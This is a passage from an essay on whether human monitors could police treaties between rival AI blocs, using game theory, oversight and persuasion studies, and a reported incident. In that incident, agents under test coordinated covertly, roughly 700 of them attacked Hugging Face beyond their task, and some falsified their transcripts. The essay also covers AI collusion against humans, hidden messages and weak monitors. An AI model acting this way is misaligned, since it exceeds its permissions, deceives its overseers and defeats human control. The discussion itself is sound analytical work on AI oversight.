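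| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing two AI systems | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks safest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At this gap, listening to the debaters improves the judge's accuracy by less than two percentage points. If the detection rate in the hardware treaty were 10%, the figure for hidden malicious code, it would fall just short of the 11% that even the patient bloc requires.

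These estimates are generous in one way, because they allow a weak overseer to check a slightly stronger AI system, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that worked best for each game, but success still fell as the target became stronger.

The study has other limits as evidence about human arbiters. All the overseers were AI models, and nobody knows where a human expert with time and tools would fall on the same scale. The misbehaving models had been told to misbehave, and the figures come from lines fitted to game results. More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, stronger attackers succeeded more often mainly because their code worked, not because they hid the malicious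 part better. Engels and colleagues warn, however, that their debates assume two real opponents, whereas advanced AI systems might collaborate to deceive the judge.

### Persuasion

A judge who cannot verify an argument may side with the more persuasive speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current AI systems are, covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI system that tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The comparison group had a neutral chat with an AI system about something else.

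| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over a neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21p, while canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by about 7p.

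The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the coached debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI systems tied with the debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly human speed and length. An arbiter could therefore impose page limits and slow the exchange, much as courts do.

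Slowing arguments down would not necessarily make them more honest. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that someone had lied to them, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Even with page limits, someone has to check the claims, though there are fewer of them.

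When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the attitude experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be little help to a bloc whose treaty an arbiter had already ended. But where a dispute can wait, it is a reason to make rulings provisional and have a second panel review them some months later.

The experiments probably overstate the danger to an arbiter in some ways. Participants were online volunteers who had no duty to be sceptical and did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. They also heard only one side. In a dispute between blocs, an equally persuasive rival would attack every claim, and Khan's results suggest that persuasive debaters can then help the judge. This protection is weaker if one bloc argues much better than the other, and the better advocate may then win a bad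 case.

### Outsiders reconstruct what 1,200 agents did

An incident in July 2026 gave outsiders a chance to try this kind of work on real AI systems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

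The investigators' two main records were a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each showing a single agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if each transcript held just one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work, to read them all. The investigators instead had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing that OpenAI supplied free.

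They established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test was scored than for the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The investigators also tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity. Human monitors could run a similar check on two blocs by comparing each side's record of the same exchange. To hide a message, a bloc would then have to persuade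 its rival to delete it too.

Complete records can still be false. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The search also missed some falsified entries that the investigators knew about. They also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

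The investigators did not examine other questions, which were outside the terms OpenAI had agreed to: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

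The investigators' access depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI first offered two days and a selection of about 285 transcripts. It gave them more time and data after they pointed out gaps, and they revised their report substantially each time. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says the removals did not affect the report's conclusions except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

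An arbiter between independent AI blocs would probably have a harder job, because no owner could hand over the agents' reasoning. A bloc accused of cheating would also have known that outsiders might read its records, and could have written them with that in mind.

### Whose tools?

METR's investigators could cover so much material only because AI agents did the reading, and they describe this reliance on AI as one of the main weaknesses of their work. The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described an action without mentioning that it was plainly malicious and deceptive.

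The investigators spot-checked what they could, but their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they had to accept much of it. All of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they thought they might not have noticed if it had.

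Human arbiters between AI blocs would face the same difficulty whenever a case was too large or too technical to handle alone. If they used one bloc's AI to read the evidence, the other bloc would have good reason to reject the result. An older or simpler AI system built by humans might satisfy both, but Engels and colleagues' estimates suggest that it would miss much of what a far more capable system tried to hide. A neutral company could build something stronger, but both blocs would be relying on that company at least as much as on the arbiters.

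Using several tools from different makers might reduce the risk. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, seven-member panels drawn from five AI models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy by discussing a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. Different tools are less likely to share a blind spot, and arbiters could concentrate on the points where the tools disagree. But if both blocs supplied tools and the tools agreed, the arbiters could not easily tell whether the tools were right or the blocs had made a secret bargain.

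Arbiters could also test a tool by planting breaches in old records and seeing whether it finds them. This would show how well the tool finds breaches, but not whether it would report every breach it found. A tool that secretly favored one bloc could report every planted breach and leave out only the real one. To rule that out, the arbiters would have to understand the tool well enough to predict what it would do in untested cases, or trust whoever built it.

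## Would rival AI systems trust humans to be neutral?

Even if human inspectors were good at finding breaches, an AI bloc might doubt that they would report their findings honestly. Before letting them in, it would want to know what the inspectors stood to gain from lying or keeping quiet.

### An outsider with little to win

Feuding parties have hired outsiders before. The clans of medieval Genoa were almost permanently at war until 1194, when the city brought in a podestà, a manager from elsewhere, to govern it. According to adambrown.info's *Self-enforcing political systems and economic growth*, a summary of a study by the economic historian Avner Greif, the arrangement lasted until 1350 and the economy boomed because the clans could safely disarm. The danger was that the podestà would join one clan against the other. In Greif's analysis, he can respond to an attack by helping the attacker,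 stopping the attack or doing nothing, so the peace depends on what each clan expects him to do.

Humans might appeal to two AI blocs for similar reasons. A third AI bloc could use its inspections to find weak points and then attack both sides. Humans too weak to beat either bloc would gain much less from that knowledge, unless they sold it.

Humans also have no designer who could have given them a hidden loyalty, whereas whoever trains an AI monitor could give it one that shows only at a critical moment. Individual people do have loyalties, but a bloc could look into their employers, debts and relatives before accepting them.

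Humans would probably also lose if either bloc won outright, because the winner would have no rival to restrain it and no more need for human monitors. This gives humans a reason to expose cheating by either side, but it doesn't make them entirely neutral. If one bloc pulled far ahead, humans who feared its victory might overlook breaches by the weaker one, and the leader would expect them to. Blocs of roughly equal strength would have less reason to worry about this bias.

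### Which humans?

The blocs would be dealing with particular people, although the discussion so far treats humanity as a single party. Some would own shares in the company that built one of the blocs. Others might live in a country whose hospitals and power grid ran on that bloc, and a ruling that shut down its data centres would hurt them directly. Governments that relied on different blocs would each try to get their own citizens appointed as arbiters. Even the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for their evidence and tools.

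Commercial arbitration offers a partial remedy. Each side picks one member of a panel, and those two choose a chair. Either bloc could then keep out people with known ties to its rival. But if each bloc picks a loyal supporter, the chair decides every case and becomes the only person worth bribing. Vetting also can't detect a loyalty that develops after the appointment.

Human judges' honesty is not enough if one bloc is much better at deceiving people. Current AI systems are already good at persuading humans, so a bloc that thought its rival was more persuasive might refuse human judges even if it believed they were completely honest.

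### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Humans' fear of a war between the blocs could make them less trustworthy as mediators. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, showed this effect in a model where a mediator advises one side on how willing the other is to fight.

Suppose two blocs share a factory's chip output, with 60% going to bloc A and 40% to bloc B. In a war, A would have a 40% chance of taking all the output, and B a 60% chance. War would cost A the equivalent of 30% of the output. A doesn't know what war would cost B, only that it could be anything from nothing to 40%. B would rather fight than keep its present share if its cost is below 20%, so A thinks there is an even chance that B is ready to fight. A can offer B more chips to keep the peace. Before A makes an offer, a human mediator tells it what B is likely to do, based on private information that is right 60% of the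 time.

These are the values that Kydd uses in his illustrations. If A believed whatever the mediator told it, its best offers would lead to the following results:

| Mediator's information about B | What the mediator tells A | Share A offers B | Chance of war, as the mediator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B would back down | B would back down | 50% | 20% |
| B would back down | B would fight | 58% | 3% |
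| B would fight | B would fight | 58% | 5% |
| B would fight | B would back down | 50% | 30% |

Telling A that B would fight makes war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about peace will always say that B would fight, whatever they know. A can work this out and therefore ignores the warning.

A can believe the mediator only if the mediator also dislikes seeing A give chips away. If the mediator would lose as much from war as A would, Kydd's formulas imply that it will be honest in both cases only if it values A's share between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as A does. The required bias grows in proportion to the mediator's losses from war, so if humans expected to lose ten times as much as A, they would have to care about A's share nearly eight times as much as A did.

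Kydd gives two historical examples. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's General Galtieri that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 Russia, which was friendlier to Serbia than to NATO, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a competing account in which the threat of invasion mattered little.

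He also cites statistical studies. One found that neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. Another found that states made more concessions in a crisis when the mediator was their ally, although many of those mediators were great powers that may have used pressure as well as information.

Two blocs that wanted advice about each other's resolve might therefore do better with partisan humans than with neutral ones. A's own human employees could tell A to make a concession and be believed. But they might know little about B. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare partly because the people who know the other side best have often come to share its views. The humans also couldn't learn whether B would fight by asking it, because B would bluff to them as it would to A.

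### Reporting a breach is different

A mediator's advice about resolve is hard to check, even afterwards. If A gives up some chips and peace follows, nobody finds out whether B would really have fought, so a mediator who lied may never be caught. A report of a breach is easier to check because it concerns something that has already happened. If an inspector reports 500 unlisted chips in a particular building, a second team can go and look. An inspector who invents the chips, or leaves them out, risks exposure and dismissal. A neutral monitor can therefore be believable even though Kydd's neutral mediator is not.

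A monitor who dreads the end of cooperation still has a motive to hide breaches, because under the hardware treaty cooperation ends for good once a breach comes to light. Kydd (2006) later found, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, that a mediator between two parties is ineffective if it cares only about cooperation or is biased towards one side. In a single round, a mediator with no commitment to honesty is credible only if it cares about the issue, takes a moderate position on it and does not have too much to lose from conflict. Humans who expected a war between AI blocs to kill them would fall far short of the last condition. But a mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference, and a monitor with many inspections ahead has such a reputation to protect.

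The press might also help. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies have more to lose from deception because their media are more likely to uncover it. That would work for AI blocs only if journalists could get at the facts. A simpler safeguard is to give inspectors less discretion. They could send every meter reading to both blocs on a fixed schedule and leave an arbiter to interpret them.

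A monitor might also want to prolong a conflict. Kydd assumes that no mediator gains from doing so, but people whose income depended on two blocs distrusting each other might have a reason to maintain that distrust.

### A mediator that follows a published rule

Game theorists also use the word "mediator" for something that acts for players without advising them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that follow a plan everyone knows in advance and act for any player who opts in, leaving the rest to act for themselves. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a game much like the hardware treaty.

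Suppose that each bloc can hand control of its chips to a mediator. If both do, the mediator keeps both within the cap. If only one does, the mediator arms that bloc. With the payoffs of the earlier example, a bloc now faces these choices:

| | Rival complies on its own | Rival arms | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc complies on its own** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bloc arms** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bloc delegates** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

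Delegating never gives a bloc less than arming, and it gives more if the rival also delegates. It always gives more than complying alone. Both blocs can therefore delegate and get 3 each, even if they will never meet again. A bloc that refuses to delegate faces no penalty beyond an armed rival, and gets the 1 it would have had without a treaty. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in symmetric games, where the players are in the same position, some mediator can always produce the best total result while leaving no player with a reason to opt out.

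The mediator needs real control, which is difficult to secure. The theory assumes that a player can't pretend to delegate while doing something else, but a bloc could hand over control of its listed chips and keep a secret stock, so the blocs would again need a monitor. Ivanov and colleagues also found that a mediator can fail if it is trained only to maximise the players' total reward. Some players refused to commit, either because the mediator's plan did not suit them or because they could exploit those who had committed. Adding constraints that made committing worthwhile for each player fixed this.

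Present-day AI systems seem willing to use such mediators. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and told each model to maximise its own points. In the mediator condition, the models proposed mediators, voted on the proposals and then decided whether to delegate to the winner. On a scale from 0, where everybody acts selfishly, to 100, where everybody cooperates, the average payoff was 7 with no help and 70 with a mediator. Contracts that let the players pay each other did slightly better, at 80.

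The weakest model, GPT-4o, sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful models, the mediator's score rose to 100. But these mediators were programs that always acted as described, so the experiment can't show whether AI systems would trust a person as much.

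Humans could hold the keys, but if the rule leaves no room for judgment, a program could do almost everything they would do. The players might not even need a program. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2019) studies when players can reach a mediator's result just by exchanging non-binding messages. The advantage of giving a human a physical key is that neither bloc can reprogram that person, although either can offer them money.

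### The price of a monitor

Suppose an honest monitor earns r more in each period than they could earn elsewhere. One bloc offers a bribe to overlook a breach. If the monitor accepts, the other bloc finds out with probability p and dismisses the monitor, who loses all future pay. The job also ends for other reasons with probability h in each period.

Future pay is worth less if the monitor is impatient and less again if the job may disappear. With the discount factor d from before, pay one period ahead is worth D = d(1 − h) times as much as pay now. Added up in the same way as the cheat's losses under the hardware treaty, all future pay is then worth rD/(1 − D). A corrupt monitor loses this with probability p, so honesty pays as long as

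bribe < p × rD/(1 − D).

The table shows the largest bribe that a monitor would refuse when r is 1 and d is 0.95. The last column assumes that only a bloc's own spying could expose the monitor, and uses the earlier example's 30% chance that each bloc's spying would find a breach.

| Chance that the job ends each period (h) | Limit if p = 0.5 | Limit if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
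| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A monitor with a secure job and an even chance of exposure would refuse a bribe of up to 9.5 periods' pay. If the job has a one-in-five chance of ending each period, that limit falls to about 1.6 periods' pay, because the monitor has less to lose.

A bloc could easily afford more than that. Hiding one breach might be worth billions of dollars to it, so the monitors' pay has to depend on what the blocs have at stake rather than on how hard the work is. To make a monitor refuse a bribe of 100 at p = 0.5, the blocs would have to pay about 10.5 per period if the job were secure, and about 63 if h were 0.2.

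Deferred pay would be cheaper. The blocs could set aside a large sum for each monitor, who would forfeit it if corruption came to light but receive it even if the job ended early. At p = 0.5, a sum of 200 would deter bribes of up to 100 on its own, whatever the value of h. But someone trustworthy would have to hold the money, and the investigation would have to continue after the job ended.

The blocs could also hire several inspectors and let any of them publish a breach. A bloc that cheated would then have to bribe every inspector to stay silent, but a bloc that wanted to frame its rival would need to bribe only one. Requiring a second team to confirm each finding makes framing harder but hiding a breach easier, so the right rule depends on whether the blocs fear false accusations or hidden breaches more.

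Threats have the same effect as bribes and can cost the bloc less, since it needn't carry out a threat that works. Promises of a reward after victory are weaker, because the bloc will have no reason to pay once it has won, and the monitor should expect this. Even money paid in advance might be worth little if one AI bloc controlled the world. A monitor who thought this through would hold out for a very high price, but someone desperate to pay for a child's treatment might not.

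### Deals behind the monitor's back

The blocs could also make a deal with each other at the humans' expense, instead of bribing the monitors. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts that AI systems would do this even if they had no loyalty to one another. To make its main argument, which is about communication, the essay imagines a pre-industrial tribe visited by colonisers from two nations that hate each other. The tribe sensibly offers each nation help against the other, but the colonisers meet each other much more often than they meet the tribe. One side hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, the other becomes suspicious and makes a counter-offer, and the two sides make a better deal with each other than the tribe could have proposed.

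AI blocs could exchange thousands of proposals while humans were still reading the first. They could also offer one another more than humans could. A small human reward for exposing a plot would matter little to blocs negotiating over whole star systems.

The essay also gives more speculative reasons. Very capable reasoners might think so much alike that each could predict the others' choices by examining its own, which would let them cooperate without communicating. Two criminals who know each other well might independently invent the same alibi in a similar way. If the systems did need to communicate, they could hide messages in ordinary text. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website says that AI systems can already send each other secret messages, even when their developers trained them separately.

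The obvious reply is that blocs conspiring against the monitor would have no monitor for their own agreement. If two blocs planned to seize everything humans own and divide it equally, each would have to trust the other to take only half. A bloc that took more than its share of assets such as chip factories and power stations could use them to overpower the other. Fast negotiation would help the blocs find a deal that suits both, but it wouldn't make their promises believable. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that if AI systems tried to build a common authority to enforce their bargain, each might try to sabotage it in its own favour. It expects them to overcome this problem, because humans sometimes manage to keep international treaties.

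The blocs would also lose the humans' monitoring. In the hardware treaty with d at 0.6, their own spying is too weak to sustain cooperation, so without the monitor each bloc's payoff drops from 3 to 1 in every period. The present value of that loss is 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 for each bloc. If they divide the humans' property equally, they gain from getting rid of the humans only if that property is worth more than 10, ignoring any fees saved.

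At d = 0.9 this protection disappears. The patient blocs' own spying is enough to sustain the treaty, so they lose nothing by dismissing the monitor, and even the smallest spoils make a conspiracy worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues' experiments suggest that repeated dealings can achieve much of what a third party would. When the same models met repeatedly without a mediator, their average score was 59, and it rose to 99 in the simulated population of more successful models. The researchers warn that methods for promoting cooperation could also help agents collude against others.

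Impatient blocs can also conspire if their secret deal is easier to police than their public treaty. The blocs wanted inspectors because hidden chips are hard to find. But if they agree to stop paying human monitors, or to refuse them entry on the same day, each can see at once whether the other has done it. The same is true of taking over a visible power station. Two blocs could therefore need humans to enforce a cap on hardware and still be able to cooperate against them on other matters. The reply is strongest against plots requiring long-term restraint that neither bloc can observe in the other.

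Blocs that could inspect each other's code, or reliably predict each other's decisions, could keep any secret bargain, but they would have little need for a human monitor. These abilities would be most dangerous if they developed after the blocs had appointed human monitors, since the humans might not notice that the blocs no longer needed them.

The temptation to conspire also depends on what the humans have. The blocs would have very little to take from monitors who earn a modest fee and control nothing else, though humanity as a whole may own a great deal. Monitors with ambitions of their own would be in more danger. In the story of children governing a city of sociopaths, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds a ritual that would make the children rulers forever, and the sociopaths look hardest for ways to collude just before it is complete. If humans used the years of rivalry to build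 an AI system that would put them in charge, both blocs would stand to lose everything to the same opponent, so each would have good reason to believe the other's promise to help stop it.

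## Why does the role depend on continuing rivalry?

Two AI blocs would value human monitors only for what the monitors add to a deal. The monitors would add nothing if the blocs had no deal to police, or could police it without help. Similarly, a surveyor who checks the boundary between two feuding farmers every year loses the work if one farmer buys the other's land, however accurate the surveys were, or if the farmers buy a measuring device they both trust.

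### What a monitor adds

Game theorists have a standard way to measure a party's contribution to a deal, called the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If parties join a group one at a time, and each receives whatever it adds to what the group can earn, that amount may depend on when it joins. In an example from an NHS England guide to the method, two players have overlapping skills, and whoever joins first gets the credit for the skills they share. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging each party's contribution over every possible order of joining.

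In the hardware treaty, two blocs earn a combined 6 per period if both comply and 2 if both arm, so compliance is worth 4. The table shows what a human monitor, H, adds in two cases. In the first, the treaty holds only if blocs A and B both sign and H inspects their sites. In the second, A and B can get 3 of the 4 without H, perhaps by capping only the large sites whose power use each can measure from outside, and need H only for the remaining 1.

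| Order of arrival | Blocs need H for everything | Blocs can get 3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, H | 4 | 1 |
| A, H, B | 0 | 0 |
| B, H, A | 0 | 0 |
| H, A, B | 0 | 0 |
| H, B, A | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4/3** | **1/3** |

When the blocs can't obtain anything without the monitor, the last of the three parties to join completes the deal and adds its full value of 4. Each party joins last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 4/3, and humans with no data centres have as much weight as either bloc. When the blocs can obtain 3 without the monitor, its share falls to 1/3 and each bloc's rises to 11/6. In general, the monitor gets a third of the value the blocs can't obtain without it. If blocs A and B merge, the new bloc can limit its own hardware without a treaty, and the monitor gets 0.

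With more than two blocs, the humans would lose bargaining power long before the last merger. Suppose there are five blocs, and each pair has its own treaty worth 4 that needs the human monitor. The Shapley value splits each treaty's worth equally among the two blocs and the humans, so the humans get 4/3 per treaty. Shapley values of separate deals add up, so the humans' total across the ten pairs is about 13.3. After one merger there are only six pairs, and the total falls to 8. With three blocs it is 4, and with two it is 4/3.

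Competition among monitors would also reduce the humans' share. If two monitors could each do the whole job, together they would get half of what a single indispensable monitor gets, and ten would get much less. Humans would therefore have to bargain as a group to keep their full weight, and an AI system built by a neutral company to do the same inspections would count as another competitor.

The Shapley value measures bargaining weight and doesn't predict how the blocs would treat anybody. It assumes that the parties divide the gains by agreement, but a bloc that could seize what humans own might see no need to bargain. If the humans' value is 0, they contribute nothing to this treaty, but that doesn't make them worthless or doomed. They may be useful for something else, or the blocs may care about them for other reasons.

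### Why more hostility does not always help

The role depends on moderate rivalry, because friendly blocs may not need a monitor and blocs that are too hostile will not sign a treaty.

To find the limits in the hardware treaty example, suppose that each bloc counts every unit its rival earns as a loss of k units to itself. At k = 0, as in the original example, a bloc is indifferent to its rival's income, and at k = 1 it minds a unit of that income as much as it values a unit of its own. Each bloc gets 3 − 3k when both comply and 1 − k when both arm, so a discovered breach lowers the cheat's payoff by 2 − 2k in every later period. The cheat gains 2 + 3k from the breach, because it also deprives the rival of 3 units.

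With a discount factor of 0.9, all future losses together are worth nine times one period's loss, so the treaty holds when

q × 9 × (2 − 2k) ≥ 2 + 3k.

As in the earlier example, the blocs' own spying detects 30% of breaches and spying plus a human monitor detects 72%.

| Hostility (k) | Detection rate needed | Treaty holds without the monitor? | Treaty holds with the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
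| 0 | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 39% | No | Yes |
| 0.75 | 94% | No | No |
| 1 | No rate is enough | No | No |

Rivalry between the blocs could create a role for human monitors, but more intense rivalry could end it. The monitor makes a difference only when k is between about 0.40 and 0.69. Below that range, the blocs can manage without one. Above it, hurting the rival is so attractive that even a good inspection system can't deter cheating, and at k = 1 neither bloc gains anything from a cap that helps both equally.

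### Profiting from other people's quarrels

The sociologist Georg Simmel named the positions that a third person can occupy between two others. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* distinguishes the impartial arbitrator or mediator, who serves the ends of the group, from the *tertius gaudens* ("the third who rejoices"), who uses the others' relationship for selfish ends. In a more aggressive form, which Simmel called *divide et impera* (divide and rule), the third person does more to set the others against each other.

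Human monitors would start as arbitrators, but they would also benefit from the rivalry. In *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel mentions small states and small political parties that gain power from conflicts between larger ones, any one of which could overpower them. A small party matters most when the large ones are evenly matched. For example, a party with three seats can decide who governs if the two larger parties have 50 and 48 seats, but not if they have 70 and 28.

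Ronald Burt developed the idea into a theory of networks in *Structural Holes* (1992). A structural hole is a gap between people or groups who have little contact. Someone who knows both sides can carry information across the gap, choose what each side hears and charge for the introduction. This advantage disappears once the two sides deal with each other directly.

Humans between AI blocs would have a weaker position than most of the brokers Burt describes. An estate agent can keep a buyer and a seller apart until both have agreed to pay, but two blocs could exchange messages without any human involvement. Without humans, though, they would have no reason to believe each other's messages. The humans' role would therefore be to make the messages credible, and it would end as soon as each bloc could confirm what the other told it.

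### How alliances shrink after a victory

Research on coalitions gives humans little reason to expect that a bloc they had helped would look after them once it had won. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), William Riker argued that when one side's gain is the other's loss, well-informed players will form coalitions just large enough to win. Any extra member takes a share of the winnings without being needed for the victory. A coalition with 60 of 100 votes, for example, could drop a member with nine votes and still have a majority.

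Victory makes some allies unnecessary in the same way, because a coalition that was only just strong enough to beat its enemy is larger than it needs to be once the enemy has gone. In January 1815, with Napoleon in exile, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their recent allies, Russia and Prussia. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* reports his view that winning sides often split after a struggle because fighting a common opponent had brought together people who couldn't cooperate in peacetime.

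But a partner that expects to be purged next has a reason not to join a purge. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a world where any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else, and where nobody can make a binding promise. Suppose that bloc A has a power of 10, bloc B has 9 and the humans have 2. A and B could together remove the humans, but B should refuse because A would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could remove B too. The humans should also refuse to help either bloc remove the other, because the remaining bloc could then remove them. All three therefore survive.

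The humans' safety in this example depends on the balance between the blocs. If A grows from 10 to 12, it outweighs B and the humans together and can then remove both without help. The humans are pivotal only while the gap between the blocs is smaller than the power the humans can add to the weaker side.

The model also requires the humans to have some power that they could add to one side. Humans who only carry out inspections have none, although governments that control chip factories or power stations might have a lot. The model assumes that the stronger side always wins, without suffering any losses. The most important assumption for AI blocs is that nobody can make binding promises. If A could prove to B that it would not attack after the humans were gone, B would lose its reason to protect them.

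### A reason to keep the rivalry going

In the Shapley example, the humans gain 4/3 from every extra period of useful rivalry, so they have a reason to delay a merger or any technology that would let the blocs check each other without them.

The monitors wouldn't want to start a war or even invent a breach, since a false accusation could end the treaty along with their jobs. They would gain more by keeping both blocs compliant but worried. A monitor could report finding no violation but add that some records were still missing. The same monitor could take years to certify a new measuring device, or mention to each side how interested the other had been in its security arrangements. A careful and honest inspector might do any of these things, so the dishonest version would be hard to detect.

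The blocs would know about this incentive. If the human monitors warned that a new system for direct checks was unreliable, the blocs might ignore the warning even if it were true, because it came from the people the system was about to replace. They might also develop such systems in secret to keep the humans from interfering or asking for a final payment. The blocs would also worry more about bribery as the monitors' jobs neared their end.

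Short contracts would remove part of an inspector's motive for wanting the rivalry to continue. Someone who serves for one year and can't return gains little from another twenty years of rivalry. But every inspector would be human, and people have a stronger reason than fees for wanting it to continue. If nothing would restrain a single victorious bloc, even unpaid inspectors might want both blocs to survive.

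For the humans, the best outcome would be a permanent rivalry mild enough to avoid war but serious enough to require their services. The blocs would keep paying fees indefinitely and would forgo whatever they could have gained by ending their rivalry. Outsiders have held similar positions for generations in the past, though never between parties like AI blocs.

### Saints between feuding tribes

No outside government controlled the Berber tribes of Morocco's central High Atlas until 1933, when French forces completed their conquest. In *Role and organisation*, the doctoral thesis behind his book *Saints of the Atlas*, Gellner describes how hereditary saints helped the tribes live without one. The saints, or *igurramen*, generally claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad. They were supposed to be pacifists who took no part in feuds and could live unprotected because the tribes revered them.

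The tribes had chiefs but normally replaced them every year. If a tribe had three clans, A, B and C, and it was A's turn to supply the chief, only B and C could vote. The chief therefore owed his position to his own clan's rivals. He also had no troops and would soon be an ordinary tribesman again. This made tyranny difficult, but it also produced weak leaders and no continuity. The saints partly made up for this. They hosted the tribe in their village for elections, usually for eight days, and persuaded reluctant voters to accept the emerging choice. They also mediated between groups, heard appeals, sheltered people who had to flee and protected travellers. When a serious case required an oath from ten or more people, they swore it at the saints' shrine.

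3:16 AM's *Saints of the Atlas 4*, a commentary on Gellner's work, points out that the saints were arbitrators, not judges, because their rulings depended on the parties' willingness to accept them. Tribes that disliked a ruling could take their disputes elsewhere. A saint also needed steady donations to pay for the hospitality people expected of him, and only a man already accepted as a saint received enough. According to Gellner, rival saints accused each other of watching from the window for visitors and hiding from those who came empty-handed.

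The saints needed the tribes to remain divided, but they didn't have to stir up trouble to keep them that way. 3:16 AM's *Saints of The Atlas 5* argues that the saints solved problems that might otherwise have led the tribes to form a state. By making life without a government tolerable, they helped prevent a government from replacing them. Human monitors who did their work well and honestly could similarly make it easier for two AI blocs to remain separate.

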